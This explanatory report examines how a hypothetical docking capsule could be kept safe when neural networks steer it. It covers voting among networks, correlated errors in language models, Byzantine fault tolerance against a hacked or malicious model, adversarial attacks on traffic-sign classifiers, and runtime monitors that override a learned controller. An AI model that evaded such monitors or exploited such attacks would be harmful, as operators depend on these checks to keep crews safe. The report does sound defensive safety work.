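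A third possibility is to vote on whole plans, such as the capsule's path over the next minute. Two good plans will rarely match, so the voter can't count identical ones. deVadoss and Artzt describe an arrangement in which one module, the leader, proposes an output and the others validate it. If they reject it, another module becomes the leader. The validating modules only have to judge whether the plan is acceptable, so a module can approve a path to the left even if it would have gone right. The capsule can then keep to the approved plan until the modules reject it, which prevents it from switching sides at every step. However, checking takes time, and if none of the networks has detected the cable, they will all approve a plan that hits it.

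For docking, voting on state estimates seems the best place to start, because the state has one correct value and other sensors can check the estimates. A yes-or-no vote on the plan could follow. This judgement rests on the geometry, since deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments with any of these arrangements.

### What shared errors do to a majority

Suppose that three networks each choose the wrong action in 5 per cent of approaches. If their errors are independent, the two-out-of-three formula gives

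3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00725

so the majority is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in half of all approaches the conditions affect the networks identically, so that they are either all right or all wrong. Each network still errs 5 per cent of the time, but the majority errs with probability

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.00725 = 0.0286

or 2.9 per cent. Voting now removes less than half of a single network's errors, instead of about six-sevenths. Five networks would bring the figure down to 2.6 per cent, and no number of them could bring it below 2.5.

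Real networks probably share difficulties by degrees. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, represent this by giving each model a score made of two parts:

Z = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε

W is the same for all the models and ε is different for each. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the models share. A model with error rate e makes a mistake when its score falls below the cutoff Φ⁻¹(e), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With very many models, about half the values of ε are positive and half negative, so the majority is wrong whenever √ρ W alone falls below the cutoff. The majority's error rate therefore approaches

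Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

For an error rate of 5 per cent and ρ = 0.6, this is about 1.7 per cent, however many models vote.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that no rule for combining the votes can beat this limit if all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. To do better, the capsule needs information that the votes don't contain, such as a laser range measurement.

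Turkmen and colleagues also consider which models to choose. If errors are independent, the best group is made up of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a weaker model can help more than a stronger one that repeats the others' mistakes. On one medical question, a group of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81 per cent gave the wrong answer, while a mixed group with an average of 72 per cent got it right. They picked this question as an illustration, so it does not show how often a mixed group does better.

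### Shared errors in text and code

The largest measurements of shared errors come from language models that answer questions or write programs, and they do not involve controlling a vehicle.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing wrong answers at random would have given 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

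Some of this agreement may arise only because one wrong answer was more plausible than the others. It still makes voting less reliable, because a wrong answer that several models share may win.

Li and Hai gave 28 language models 1,557 items to approve or reject, including factual claims, solutions to maths problems and short programs. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. When the same model voted repeatedly with some randomness in its answers, the median correlation between its runs was 1.00, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than a single run. The average correlation between openly available models from different families was about 0.6. The researchers could not estimate a correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, so these averages leave out some pairs.

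The study also tested rules other than a simple majority. As in a reactor's protection system, the best number of votes to require depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A majority vote had an average loss of 60.25 on the scale used. Choosing the threshold according to the harm from each kind of mistake, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and taking the measured correlations into account reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement therefore came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, which a designer can do without knowing the correlations. In the capsule, this might mean that all three networks have to approve "continue" but any one can call for "hold".

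Requiring unanimity gives less protection than it seems to. Li and Hai show that if the models' errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by a smaller majority, because the same thing may have misled every model.

The experiment on AI-written programs is a closer parallel to Knight and Leveson's. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They discarded the 41 per cent of programs that failed a few basic tests, then checked which of the other tests each remaining program failed.

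If one program fails six tests out of 30 and another fails five, we would expect them to share 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 failure by chance. About 66 per cent of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 72 per cent did on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed. The calculation treats all the tests in each category as equally hard, so part of the excess arises because some tests are harder than others. Shared failures make voting less reliable whatever their cause, and Eckhardt and Lee's model shows that uneven difficulty is enough to make separate versions fail together.

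Voting raised average reliability, the share of cases in which the system passed every test for a problem, only slightly, from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The gain was less than half of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and about a quarter when one model had written all of them. Changing the instructions made almost no difference. The best combination of two models reached 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of the strongest model alone.

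Nogueira and colleagues then read about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of working out how its squares were connected. The study did not include the largest models or problems that were very easy or very hard, so the exact reliabilities would not carry over to other tasks.

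The two studies seem to disagree about whether better models make more similar errors, but they measured different things and could both be correct. Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models chose the same wrong answer, and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues measured whether models failed on the same tests, and found that stronger models had less similar failures. Spacecraft designers therefore shouldn't assume that better networks will be more independent.

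### Voting among image networks

Experiments with road images come closer to the capsule's problem, though they test object recognition rather than steering. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) compares two kinds of variety using pictures from a driving simulator. Either up to five different networks processed the same picture, or one network processed pictures from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart.

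With a single network, 80.6 per cent of detections were correct on average. With three different networks, at least one was right in 93.2 per cent of cases, and with five, in 95.6 per cent. Extra cameras helped less, raising the figure to 86.7 per cent with three and 90.3 per cent with five. Similar designs also added less than different ones. Three networks from the YOLO family of object detectors reached 86.9 per cent together, while the best mixed group of three reached 94.7 per cent.

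These percentages are the best any voter could achieve, because they count a case as correct if even one network was right. In practice, a voter has no sure way to identify the correct network. On a standard measure of finding objects without inventing false ones, a majority vote among the three different networks scored 0.560, below the 0.588 of the best single network. Four networks scored 0.609, but adding a fifth, weaker network lowered the score to 0.559. With several cameras, each addition lowered the score. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the outer cameras, because Nagao and Machida graded them on what the central camera could see.

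To test voting under attack, Gao and colleagues trained three networks on German traffic signs and then altered the test images slightly, in small steps that each pushed a network further towards a wrong answer. They counted an error as severe if it could lead to a serious accident, such as reading a limit of 30 kilometres an hour as 80. The evaluation set had about 6,300 images. The voting methods in the last two rows of the table give the safer networks more weight, and the method in the final row also uses each network's confidence in its answer.

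| | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Severe errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.3% | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.3% | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.2% | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 97.9% | 61.7% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.2% | 60.7% | 62 |
| Weighted vote with confidence | 98.4% | 62.2% | 48 |

On normal images, the majority vote was slightly worse than the best network. Under attack, it was about five percentage points more accurate than any single network, but it made nearly three times as many severe errors as EfficientNetB0. This is probably in part because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest network, when all three disagreed. Weighted voting with confidence did best on both accuracy and severe errors. The paper describes the gains under attack as large, but it compares the votes only with AlexNet, so the gains look larger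 than they would against the strongest network.

In the only set of safety-based weights that the paper gives, EfficientNetB0 has 57 per cent of the total, so it should decide every weighted vote. On normal images, the weighted vote had exactly the same results as EfficientNetB0. Under attack the two differed, which suggests that the single networks and the voting systems may have been tested on different altered images. If so, part of the apparent gain from voting comes from how the test was run. On a second set of signs, accuracy under attack was 91.0 per cent for the majority vote, 92.1 for EfficientNetB0 and 93.1 for weighted voting with confidence.

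So voting can help against deliberate attacks if the voter accounts for each network's performance and confidence. Whether this would help the capsule is less clear, because confidence is useful only when misled networks report lower confidence, and networks misled by glare may not.

### Applying Byzantine fault tolerance to AI

deVadoss and Artzt propose treating an unreliable or malicious AI model like a faulty computer in Lamport's problem. Several models would receive the same input, exchange messages and act only when enough of them agreed. To tolerate f faulty models, the system needs at least 3f + 1, and 2f + 1 have to approve an action. With four models and one fault, three have to approve, so at least two of the three are working properly.

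This gives useful protection if only one model is faulty. An attacker who took over one of the four could not make the capsule fire its thrusters unless two others also voted to fire them. The guarantee holds however the faulty model behaves, so engineers don't have to predict what a hacked or badly trained network might do.

But the guarantee holds only if no more than one of the four models is wrong, and a shared error can make several wrong at once. Suppose each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Even with independent errors, two or more are wrong 1.4 per cent of the time. If the models behave identically in half of all cases, as in the earlier example, the figure rises to 3.2 per cent. In most of the additional cases all four are wrong in the same way, so the system carries out their command. If exactly two are wrong, neither side has the three votes it needs, and the system can at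 least detect that it has no decision.

deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge this. They write that the guarantee is void if one flaw affects more than f models, and that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend making the models as different as possible, but the measurements from text, code and images suggest that this will only partly solve the problem.

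In the paper's self-driving car example, four modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while a fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake. The majority overrules the fifth module, and the car drives on. The paper treats this as a success because the object really is a bag. But the same votes would also make the car drive on if the object were a person. The agreement procedure cannot distinguish a single faulty module from the only one that detected the danger. Braking unnecessarily on an empty road does little harm, so it would be better to let a minority of modules trigger it.

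### Disagreement as a warning

Even when a vote picks the wrong answer, disagreement among the networks can reveal that something is wrong. A single network's mistake goes unnoticed unless something else checks its output. If three networks disagree about where the docking port is, at least one must be wrong, and the capsule can respond without knowing which one.

Suppose the same three networks, each with a 5 per cent error rate, choose between "continue" and "hold", and the alarm sounds whenever they are not unanimous. If their errors are independent, the alarm sounds for 98 per cent of the majority's mistakes, because all three are very rarely wrong together. If they behave identically in half of all approaches, it sounds for only 12 per cent of the majority's mistakes, because all three networks are wrong together in the rest.

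The alarm can also interrupt an approach needlessly. In the second case it would sound in about one approach in 14, and the majority would have been right in 95 per cent of those alarms. Aborting that often might be acceptable early in an approach to the station, when the crew can try again, but not during a landing burn.

The driving simulator results suggest how such an alarm might perform with real networks, although Nagao and Machida did not test one. All three of their different networks were right in 70 per cent of cases, all three were wrong in about 7 per cent, and only some were right in the remaining 23 per cent. An alarm could have caught mistakes in this last group, but it would have missed an object that none of the networks detected.

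An alarm based on thruster commands would sound needlessly whenever one network chose to pass left and another right. Comparing the networks' state estimates avoids this. If one network puts the docking port 40 centimetres to the left of where the others put it, at least one estimate is wrong. The voter still needs a tolerance, and it should wait for several disagreements in a row if there is time, as with the Shuttle's sensors.

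After the alarm sounds, a controller outside the group of networks has to take over. deVadoss and Artzt suggest handing control to a person or to a safe mode when the models' outputs do not agree. In the last few metres, the capsule would have to rely on its backup controller, which uses its own rangefinder.

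## How can a simple controller overrule a learned one in time?

The imaginary capsule's backup controller cannot dock, but engineers have checked it in advance. The Simplex architecture, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, makes such a controller responsible for safety and leaves performance to a more complicated one. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, describes how the unverified, complicated controller normally runs the machine while a verified decision module checks each of its commands. If a command would lead, within one time step, to a state from which the backup might not be able to keep the machine safe, the backup takes over.

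### Watching a controller from outside

Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which monitors a running controller and replaces or changes its commands before they become unsafe. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) divide a Simplex system into a main controller, a backup controller, a monitor that checks for safety limit violations, and decision logic that selects the command the machine receives.

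In the capsule, the monitor and the decision logic would sit between the voter and the thrusters. They would receive the voter's command and the capsule's position and speed, but no information about how the networks produced that command. Engineers could therefore retrain the networks without repeating the safety proof. Like the protection computer, the monitor could stop a dangerous command that all three networks agreed on.

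The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor called over the radio three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system acts regardless of why the pilot has stopped flying. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the terrain.

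### The safe set

A capsule's state includes its position and speed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety limit now from states that are safe. A capsule one metre from the station and closing at two metres a second has not hit anything yet, but its thrusters cannot stop it in one metre. The safe set contains only the states from which the backup controller can keep the capsule within its limits indefinitely.

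The decision logic allows a command only if the capsule would still be in the safe set after carrying it out for one step. Otherwise, the backup takes over, and by definition it keeps the capsule in the safe set. Either way, the next step also starts in the safe set, so the same argument applies again. This proof holds however bad the learned controller is. Even if it issued random commands, the capsule would stay safe, although it would probably never dock.

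The backup also needs a safe place to finish. A capsule that stops near a station usually starts to drift, because the two are on slightly different orbits. Hobbs and colleagues give two exceptions in a standard simplified model. A craft at rest directly ahead of or behind its target, on the same orbit, stays there without thrust. A craft can also circle the target with its engines off, on an ellipse twice as long in the direction of travel as it is high. The backup only has to reach one of these with propellant left.

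### A refusal at 100 metres

Suppose that the capsule is 100 metres from the station and closing at 1.98 metres a second. Its thrusters can change its speed by 0.02 metres a second every second, and its computers send one command a second. Drift is small over such a short approach, so we can ignore it. With braking a = 0.02 m/s², the stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 1.98²/0.04 = 98.01 metres

The capsule is in the safe set, with 1.99 metres to spare. The table gives the result of each possible command one second later.

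| Command | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 2.00 | 98.01 | 100.00 | No |
| Coast | 1.98 | 98.02 | 98.01 | Yes, by 1 cm |
| Brake fully | 1.96 | 98.03 | 96.04 | Yes |

If the learned controller commands the capsule to speed up, the decision logic blocks the command. If the capsule carried it out, it would hit the station almost a minute and a half later at about 28 centimetres a second, even if it then braked fully all the way. The command looks harmless because it changes the speed by only 1 per cent while the station is still far away, so an astronaut who waited until the approach looked too fast would act too late to prevent the collision.

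A Simplex switch responds to the refusal by handing the thrusters to the backup, which brakes fully. A filter instead changes the command as little as possible. It could allow a forward thrust of about 0.0001 m/s², half a per cent of the maximum, which in practice means coasting. The two methods differ for only one second here. If the capsule then coasted for another second, it would have 96.04 metres left and need 98.01 to stop, so the filter would have to brake during that second at more than 99 per cent of full thrust.

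The same calculation gives a speed limit for every distance, v = √(2ad), where d is the distance to the station. The limit is 2 metres a second at 100 metres, 1 at 25 metres and 0.63 at 10 metres. Designers could start from this formula when they set the table of limits in the capsule's protection computer. The earlier example of 10 centimetres a second at 10 metres is well below the limit.

### How the filter chooses a command

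Let v be the closing speed and u the acceleration towards the station, which can be anything from −a (full braking) to a. The spare distance is

h = d − v²/(2a)

While the capsule is closing, it is in the safe set as long as h is not negative. The distance falls at the rate v and the speed rises at the rate u, so

dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a)

Full braking makes this zero, so the spare distance stays the same all the way to a stop. Weaker braking, or any acceleration, reduces that distance.

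The function h is a control barrier function: it is zero at the edge of the safe set, positive inside, and the thrusters can always stop it from falling too fast. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. It has to fall more slowly as the capsule gets closer to the edge, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For a closing capsule, the condition becomes

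u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

If u_des is the learned controller's command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise (u − u_des)², subject to u ≤ a(γh/v − 1) and −a ≤ u ≤ a

With thrust in only one direction, the filter sends the learned controller's command or the limit, whichever is lower. In three dimensions, each safety limit becomes a linear inequality on the thrust, and the computer solves a quadratic program, a standard problem with reliable solution methods. In the docking example, full braking always satisfies the condition, so the problem always has a solution. With several limits, engineers have to prove that at least one command satisfies them all.

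γ determines how early the filter intervenes. At 100 metres, h is 1.99. With γ = 1 per second, the limit on u is 0.0001 m/s², so the capsule can coast. With γ = 0.1 per second, the limit is −0.018 m/s², so the filter brakes at 90 per cent of full thrust. At this speed, the lower value would allow coasting only beyond about 118 metres. Raising γ gives the learned controller more freedom but makes the braking later and harder.

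The formula assumes that the filter can adjust the thrust continuously. If the computer holds each command for a second, h can fall slightly below zero before the next one, so engineers have to add a margin or use the one-step check in the table.

### Switching, filtering and predicting

A switch is easier to understand and verify, but it intervenes abruptly. Hobbs and colleagues compare it with a car whose safety system can only brake as hard as possible. A filter is gentler and can enforce several limits at once, but it needs more computation and a smooth mathematical description of the safe set. It should also have a backup controller in case it finds no solution. In a simulation of an object accelerating towards an obstacle, the switches and filters gave the main controller similar room to operate, though the filters intervened slightly earlier.

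Both methods are straightforward for the capsule because a formula describes its safe set. For a craft that turns, flexes or has to avoid several objects, engineers may find no such formula, or only one that covers a small part of the true safe set. The computer can instead simulate, during the flight, one step of the learned controller's command followed by everything the backup would do afterwards. The command passes if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe. In the docking example, the computer would simulate one second of acceleration and 100 seconds of braking, and find that the capsule needed 1.99 metres more than it had.

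Prediction also makes it easier to account for changes to the station. When the station gets a new module, engineers can update its model instead of recalculating the whole safe set. However, model errors affect the prediction more as the path gets longer. A simulation that checks the path only at separate moments can also miss a violation between them.

The backup also doesn't have to succeed every time, because if it fails to find a new escape path, the craft can follow the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated 50-kilogram spacecraft that has to stay outside a zone reaching half a kilometre from its target. The backup is an optimisation program that searches for a path to one of the engine-off ellipses, and the main controller keeps control only while such a path exists. The backup could contain a neural network, because a separate check accepts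 or rejects each path. A neural network would not suit the imaginary capsule, whose backup has to work when the networks don't, but it would let engineers use a better planner where a simple one is too cautious.

### Results on spacecraft problems

Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*, applied Simplex to a small satellite, about 10 by 20 by 30 centimetres. They proved mathematically that the commands from the backup controller, the decision module and the whole system always satisfied a set of rules about the actuators' limits. The proof guarantees that the system never demands more than the hardware can deliver, but not that the satellite points in a safe direction.

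*Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* by Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) considers a spacecraft that must keep one axis within a fixed angle of a chosen direction while unknown torques disturb it. Because the torques could push the craft onto many different paths, predicting a single path is not enough. At each update, the computer instead calculates a box containing every state the craft could reach under the main controller's command, given any torque up to an agreed limit. It then calculates a series of such boxes for the backup controller. It passes the command only if every box stays within the allowed angle and the last one lies inside a region that the researchers had proved safe.

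Abate and colleagues tested this on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A person with a joystick gave potentially unsafe commands, and the system overrode them when necessary. The system updated every tenth of a second, and the calculation took about a millisecond each time. The joystick was a reasonable substitute for a learned controller because the system does not assume anything about where commands come from. The guarantee still depends on the limit for the disturbing torque.

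Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory and their partners have combined runtime assurance with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Earlier studies applied the combination to simulated docking. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) applied it to physical drones that imitated the motion of spacecraft.

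The task was to inspect another spacecraft, modelled as a sphere with 99 points on its surface. The inspecting craft had a mass of 12 kilograms and a maximum thrust of one newton along each axis. Its network received a reward for the number of points inspected and a penalty for using propellant. Dunlap and colleagues trained 20 networks and selected four. Two circled the target, while the other two earned the highest rewards with more complicated and efficient manoeuvres.

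A filter with control barrier functions enforced six limits. One was the stopping-distance rule from the docking example, rearranged as a maximum closing speed. Another kept the craft within a kilometre of its target, a third lowered the permitted speed as the craft approached, and the other three capped the speed along each axis at one metre a second. At 60 metres from the target's centre, the stopping-distance rule would allow a closing speed of about 2.8 metres a second, but the limit that tightened on approach allowed only 0.32.

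The drones flew inside a cage while cameras on the ground measured their positions. A second filter, based on how drones fly, kept them from hitting the walls or each other. The researchers used the networks without further training and reported that both the networks and the spacecraft filter coped with real disturbances.

This is useful evidence that the software works outside a simulation, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. Every experiment used one inspecting craft, starting from the same position. The cameras supplied far better measurements than a spacecraft might have, and the model ignored attitude by assuming the craft always pointed at the target. The experiments therefore tested the filter's response to disturbances much more thoroughly than its response to wrong information.

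### Avoiding needless takeovers

Users may switch off a safety system that intervenes too often. The F-16 system's designers ranked its requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Preventing collisions was the system's purpose, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, ranking it last was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off.

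In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a limit. Pilots should not regard a recovery as a nuisance if the system starts it less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. The capsule would need a similar rule for when the docking latches catch, because backing away could then damage both craft.

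Waiting until the last moment leaves little room for error, however. In the docking example, the decision to coast depends on a single centimetre. A larger buffer protects against measurement errors but causes more false takeovers.

### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the backup in the original Simplex architecture keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is simple and safe, but a single bad command from the learned controller would end the docking. Returning control as soon as the rule permits can cause a different problem.

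Suppose the capsule is moving at its speed limit of 10 centimetres a second. The learned controller commands acceleration, so the backup brakes the capsule to 8. The next acceleration would only bring it back to 10, so the decision logic allows it. One second later the backup has to brake again. In this cycle, which engineers call chatter, the thrusters fire forwards and backwards in alternate seconds, which wastes propellant and wears out the valves.

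One solution is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. If the capsule has to slow to 4 centimetres a second before the learned controller regains control, the cycle lasts six seconds instead of two. Switching slows but continues as long as the learned controller keeps accelerating. Designers can also make the backup keep control for a fixed time, until the craft reaches a particular state, or until a person has assessed the problem. Hobbs and colleagues call such a system latched. The F-16 system stays latched only until the aircraft will clear the ground.

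Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues' version for neural networks, has two rules for returning control to the network. The simpler rule returns control once the system is a minimum distance from the boundary at which the backup takes over. The other simulates the network in control for a number of steps and returns control only if the simulation triggers no takeover. In the speed-limit example, the simulation would show the excessive acceleration within two seconds, and the backup would keep control. Neither rule weakens the safety guarantee, because the decision module still checks every command after the network regains control.

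The network can also learn while the backup is flying. It runs in shadow mode, where its commands have no effect on the machine. The computer simulates one step of each command and penalises the network for any command from which the backup might not have recovered. This is meant to avoid returning control to a network that would repeat its mistake.

Phan and colleagues tested this kind of training on a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright. During training, they replaced each dangerous command from some networks with a safe one, and those networks learned from the replacement. Other networks learned from their own dangerous commands and received a penalty for them. The researchers then tested the networks from 1,000 random starting positions. The networks trained on replacements gave a dangerous command in every test, after about 15 steps on average. The penalised networks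 gave none in 500 steps. Both training algorithms in the experiment produced this result.

This is probably because a network doesn't learn to avoid bad commands if it is never trained on their consequences. A safety filter used in training can therefore leave the network dependent on the filter. A pendulum is much simpler than a spacecraft, though, and changing a network during a flight would make its earlier test results less relevant. For a crewed capsule, recording the network's mistakes in flight and retraining it on the ground would be more cautious.

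### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the monitor receives the capsule's true position and speed. Suppose the rangefinder reads 100 metres when the capsule is 98 metres from the station. The monitor allows one more second of coasting before full braking, and the capsule hits the station at about 28 centimetres a second. An error in speed is more serious. If the monitor receives a closing speed of 1.98 metres a second when the true speed is 2.08, the capsule needs 108 metres to stop, ten more than the monitor calculates.

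Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from the spare distance, but the size of that error is hard to determine when a network estimates the position from camera images. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that such a network report its uncertainty with each estimate, and report "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. A network given misleading images might still report too little uncertainty, which is another reason to give the monitor its own rangefinder.

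The proof also assumes that the thrusters perform as expected and that any disturbance stays within its limit. If the thrusters deliver 10 per cent less thrust, the stopping distance from 1.98 metres a second increases from 98 to 109 metres. Designers can allow for this by using a deceleration of 0.018 m/s² in the calculation, which lowers the maximum speed at 100 metres from 2.00 to 1.90 metres a second. A robust control barrier function applies the same idea to a range of disturbances by requiring the safety condition to hold for the worst one. A thruster that sticks open would probably fall outside that range, because a range wide enough to include it might leave no safe approach.

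The guarantee also fails if the backup and the networks share a fault, such as a wrong position estimate or a failed braking thruster. To ensure that the checker itself works, Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping each part simple enough to verify separately and proving that the parts work together. They also recommend checks for missing signals and implausible data.

The system then needs a rule for when one of these checks fails. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a part it depends on has failed. This makes sense when a trained pilot is flying, but in the capsule it would leave the networks in control with no protection. A failed monitor should trigger the default action for that stage of the flight.

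The monitor, like the protection computer's table, covers only dangers that engineers have written down as limits. It won't protect an astronaut working outside, for example, unless someone has defined a zone around that person. The limits can also conflict, because braking hard near the station directs thruster exhaust at it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could help find missing assumptions in written requirements, but insist on an independent check of the results. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test whether this would find dangers that engineers miss.

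The main benefit remains despite these weaknesses. Engineers can measure a rangefinder's error or a thruster's minimum force much more easily than they can predict a network's response to every possible picture. But the guarantee depends on those measurements and the list of limits being correct.

Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can do the whole job, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more to target.

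### Proving a controller before the flight

Another approach is to use AI only to design the controller. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) had language models propose the numbers in a short control formula and in a certificate, a mathematical argument that the formula works. A separate program checked each certificate. The spacecraft would carry only the finished formula.

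For docking, the certificate is a function V that measures how far the spacecraft is from being at rest at its target, combining position and speed. The checker verifies that V shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in every one-second step:

V(next state) ≤ ρV(present state), with ρ less than 1

After n steps, V is at most ρⁿ times its starting value. This guarantees a time by which the craft will be within its docking tolerance of 2 centimetres and 2 centimetres a second. A further check proves that the craft never exceeds a speed limit that falls as it approaches. The checker used exact fractions for docking, so rounding could not hide an error, and the best designs also passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

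The task covered only the last 1.1 to 1.3 metres of an approach. Each method had 20 runs, and the table gives the median guaranteed docking time.

| Method | Guaranteed docking time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 |
| Conventional optimiser that also improves the certificate | 40 |
| Standard conventional design method | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 |

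The best language models clearly beat the standard method. The improved conventional optimiser closed most of that gap, with no statistically detectable difference between it and either leading model, so language models have no proven advantage over good conventional design for this problem.

Engineers who want a provable controller should make proof part of the design process from the beginning. In a separate experiment without language models, 515 of 10,120 new proposals had valid certificates when the search kept certified designs as it went along. None did when the search ignored certificates, and a later attempt to find certificates for 9,399 of the resulting controllers succeeded for only two.

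The guarantees also have limits. The main docking results assume that thrusters have unlimited strength. Jain and colleagues later added a limit of 0.2 m/s², ten times the imaginary capsule's thrust, and obtained proofs for 11 of the 12 docking designs they checked. They also added measurement errors. The proofs tolerated a combined error of only about 0.5 to 1 millimetre in position and 0.5 to 1 millimetre a second in speed, and dirt on a sensor could easily cause a larger error.

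A proved formula would be a good backup controller, and for a simple docking it might replace the learned controller. But it would still depend on an accurate estimate of the capsule's position and speed.

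## Which safeguards work without the flight software?

Some devices respond directly to a pressure, a temperature, a current or a missing signal, so a mistake in the flight software cannot stop them from working. They don't need a running computer, electrical power or a good estimate of the capsule's position, all of which even a backup controller with a mathematical proof needs. Most of them can only open or close something, though.

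NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019) ranks the ways to deal with hazards in equipment for the International Space Station. Engineers should first try to remove the hazard through design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and rely on procedures only as a last resort. Unless NASA agrees otherwise, equipment must stay safe without help from the crew or the ground if the station's power suddenly fails.

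### Valves, thermostats and timers

A pressure-relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank or pipe overcomes a spring, and it closes when the pressure falls. A burst disk is a thin metal sheet that tears at a set pressure and stays open. Many spacecraft use high-pressure gas to push propellant out of its tank. They need these devices because the tank can rupture if the regulator between it and the gas supply sticks open.

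NASA's *Standard for the Control of Catastrophic Hazards in Human-Rated Spacecraft Propulsion Systems* (2026) requires relief devices that keep the pressure within design limits even after the worst combination of two failures. Only parts that can withstand the full supply pressure are exempt. Designers need special approval to rely instead on a computer that monitors the pressure and closes valves, because the software or power might be unavailable when the pressure rises. The standard comes from NASA's Johnson Space Center and is not mandatory across the agency.

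Relief valves can also fail, because propellant vapour can corrode the valve, or propellant can freeze at its outlet and block it. Adding a second identical valve may not help, because the same vapour reaches both. NASA therefore calls for a sealed barrier in front of the valve, such as a burst disk, with a test port between them so that technicians can check each one. Even a working valve can cause trouble near a station, because gas escaping on one side pushes the capsule.

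The capsule's thruster valves spring shut when they lose power, as NASA's station rules require, so a cut wire, a dead battery or a deliberate cut-off will close them. A valve with dirt in it may not close fully, so there has to be another valve upstream. Valves can also fail to open. According to NASA, this has happened on several vehicles when other engines started or stopped and the pressure surge held a valve shut. A cut-off that closed all the capsule's thrusters just before the backup controller tried to brake might cause such a surge, so engineers would need to test that sequence.

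A mechanical thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as it warms and breaks the heater's circuit. Neither "on" nor "off" is always safe for a propellant heater. Hydrazine, a common thruster propellant, contracts when it freezes and can burst a pipe when it expands on thawing. It can also explode if it gets too hot. The propulsion standard requires a margin of at least 3°C above a propellant's freezing point and 28°C below its demonstrated safe limit, plus an allowance for errors in the thermal model.

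Engineers often wire two thermostats in series so that one can still switch the heater off if the other's contacts stick closed. They can also choose a heater too weak to overheat the propellant even if it stays on permanently, which NASA describes as typical practice. But a thermostat controls only its own heater and can't stop heat from other sources. On the Shuttle mission STS-9, a leak and fire helped to heat a valve in a power unit to about 260°C, and the hydrazine trapped inside exploded.

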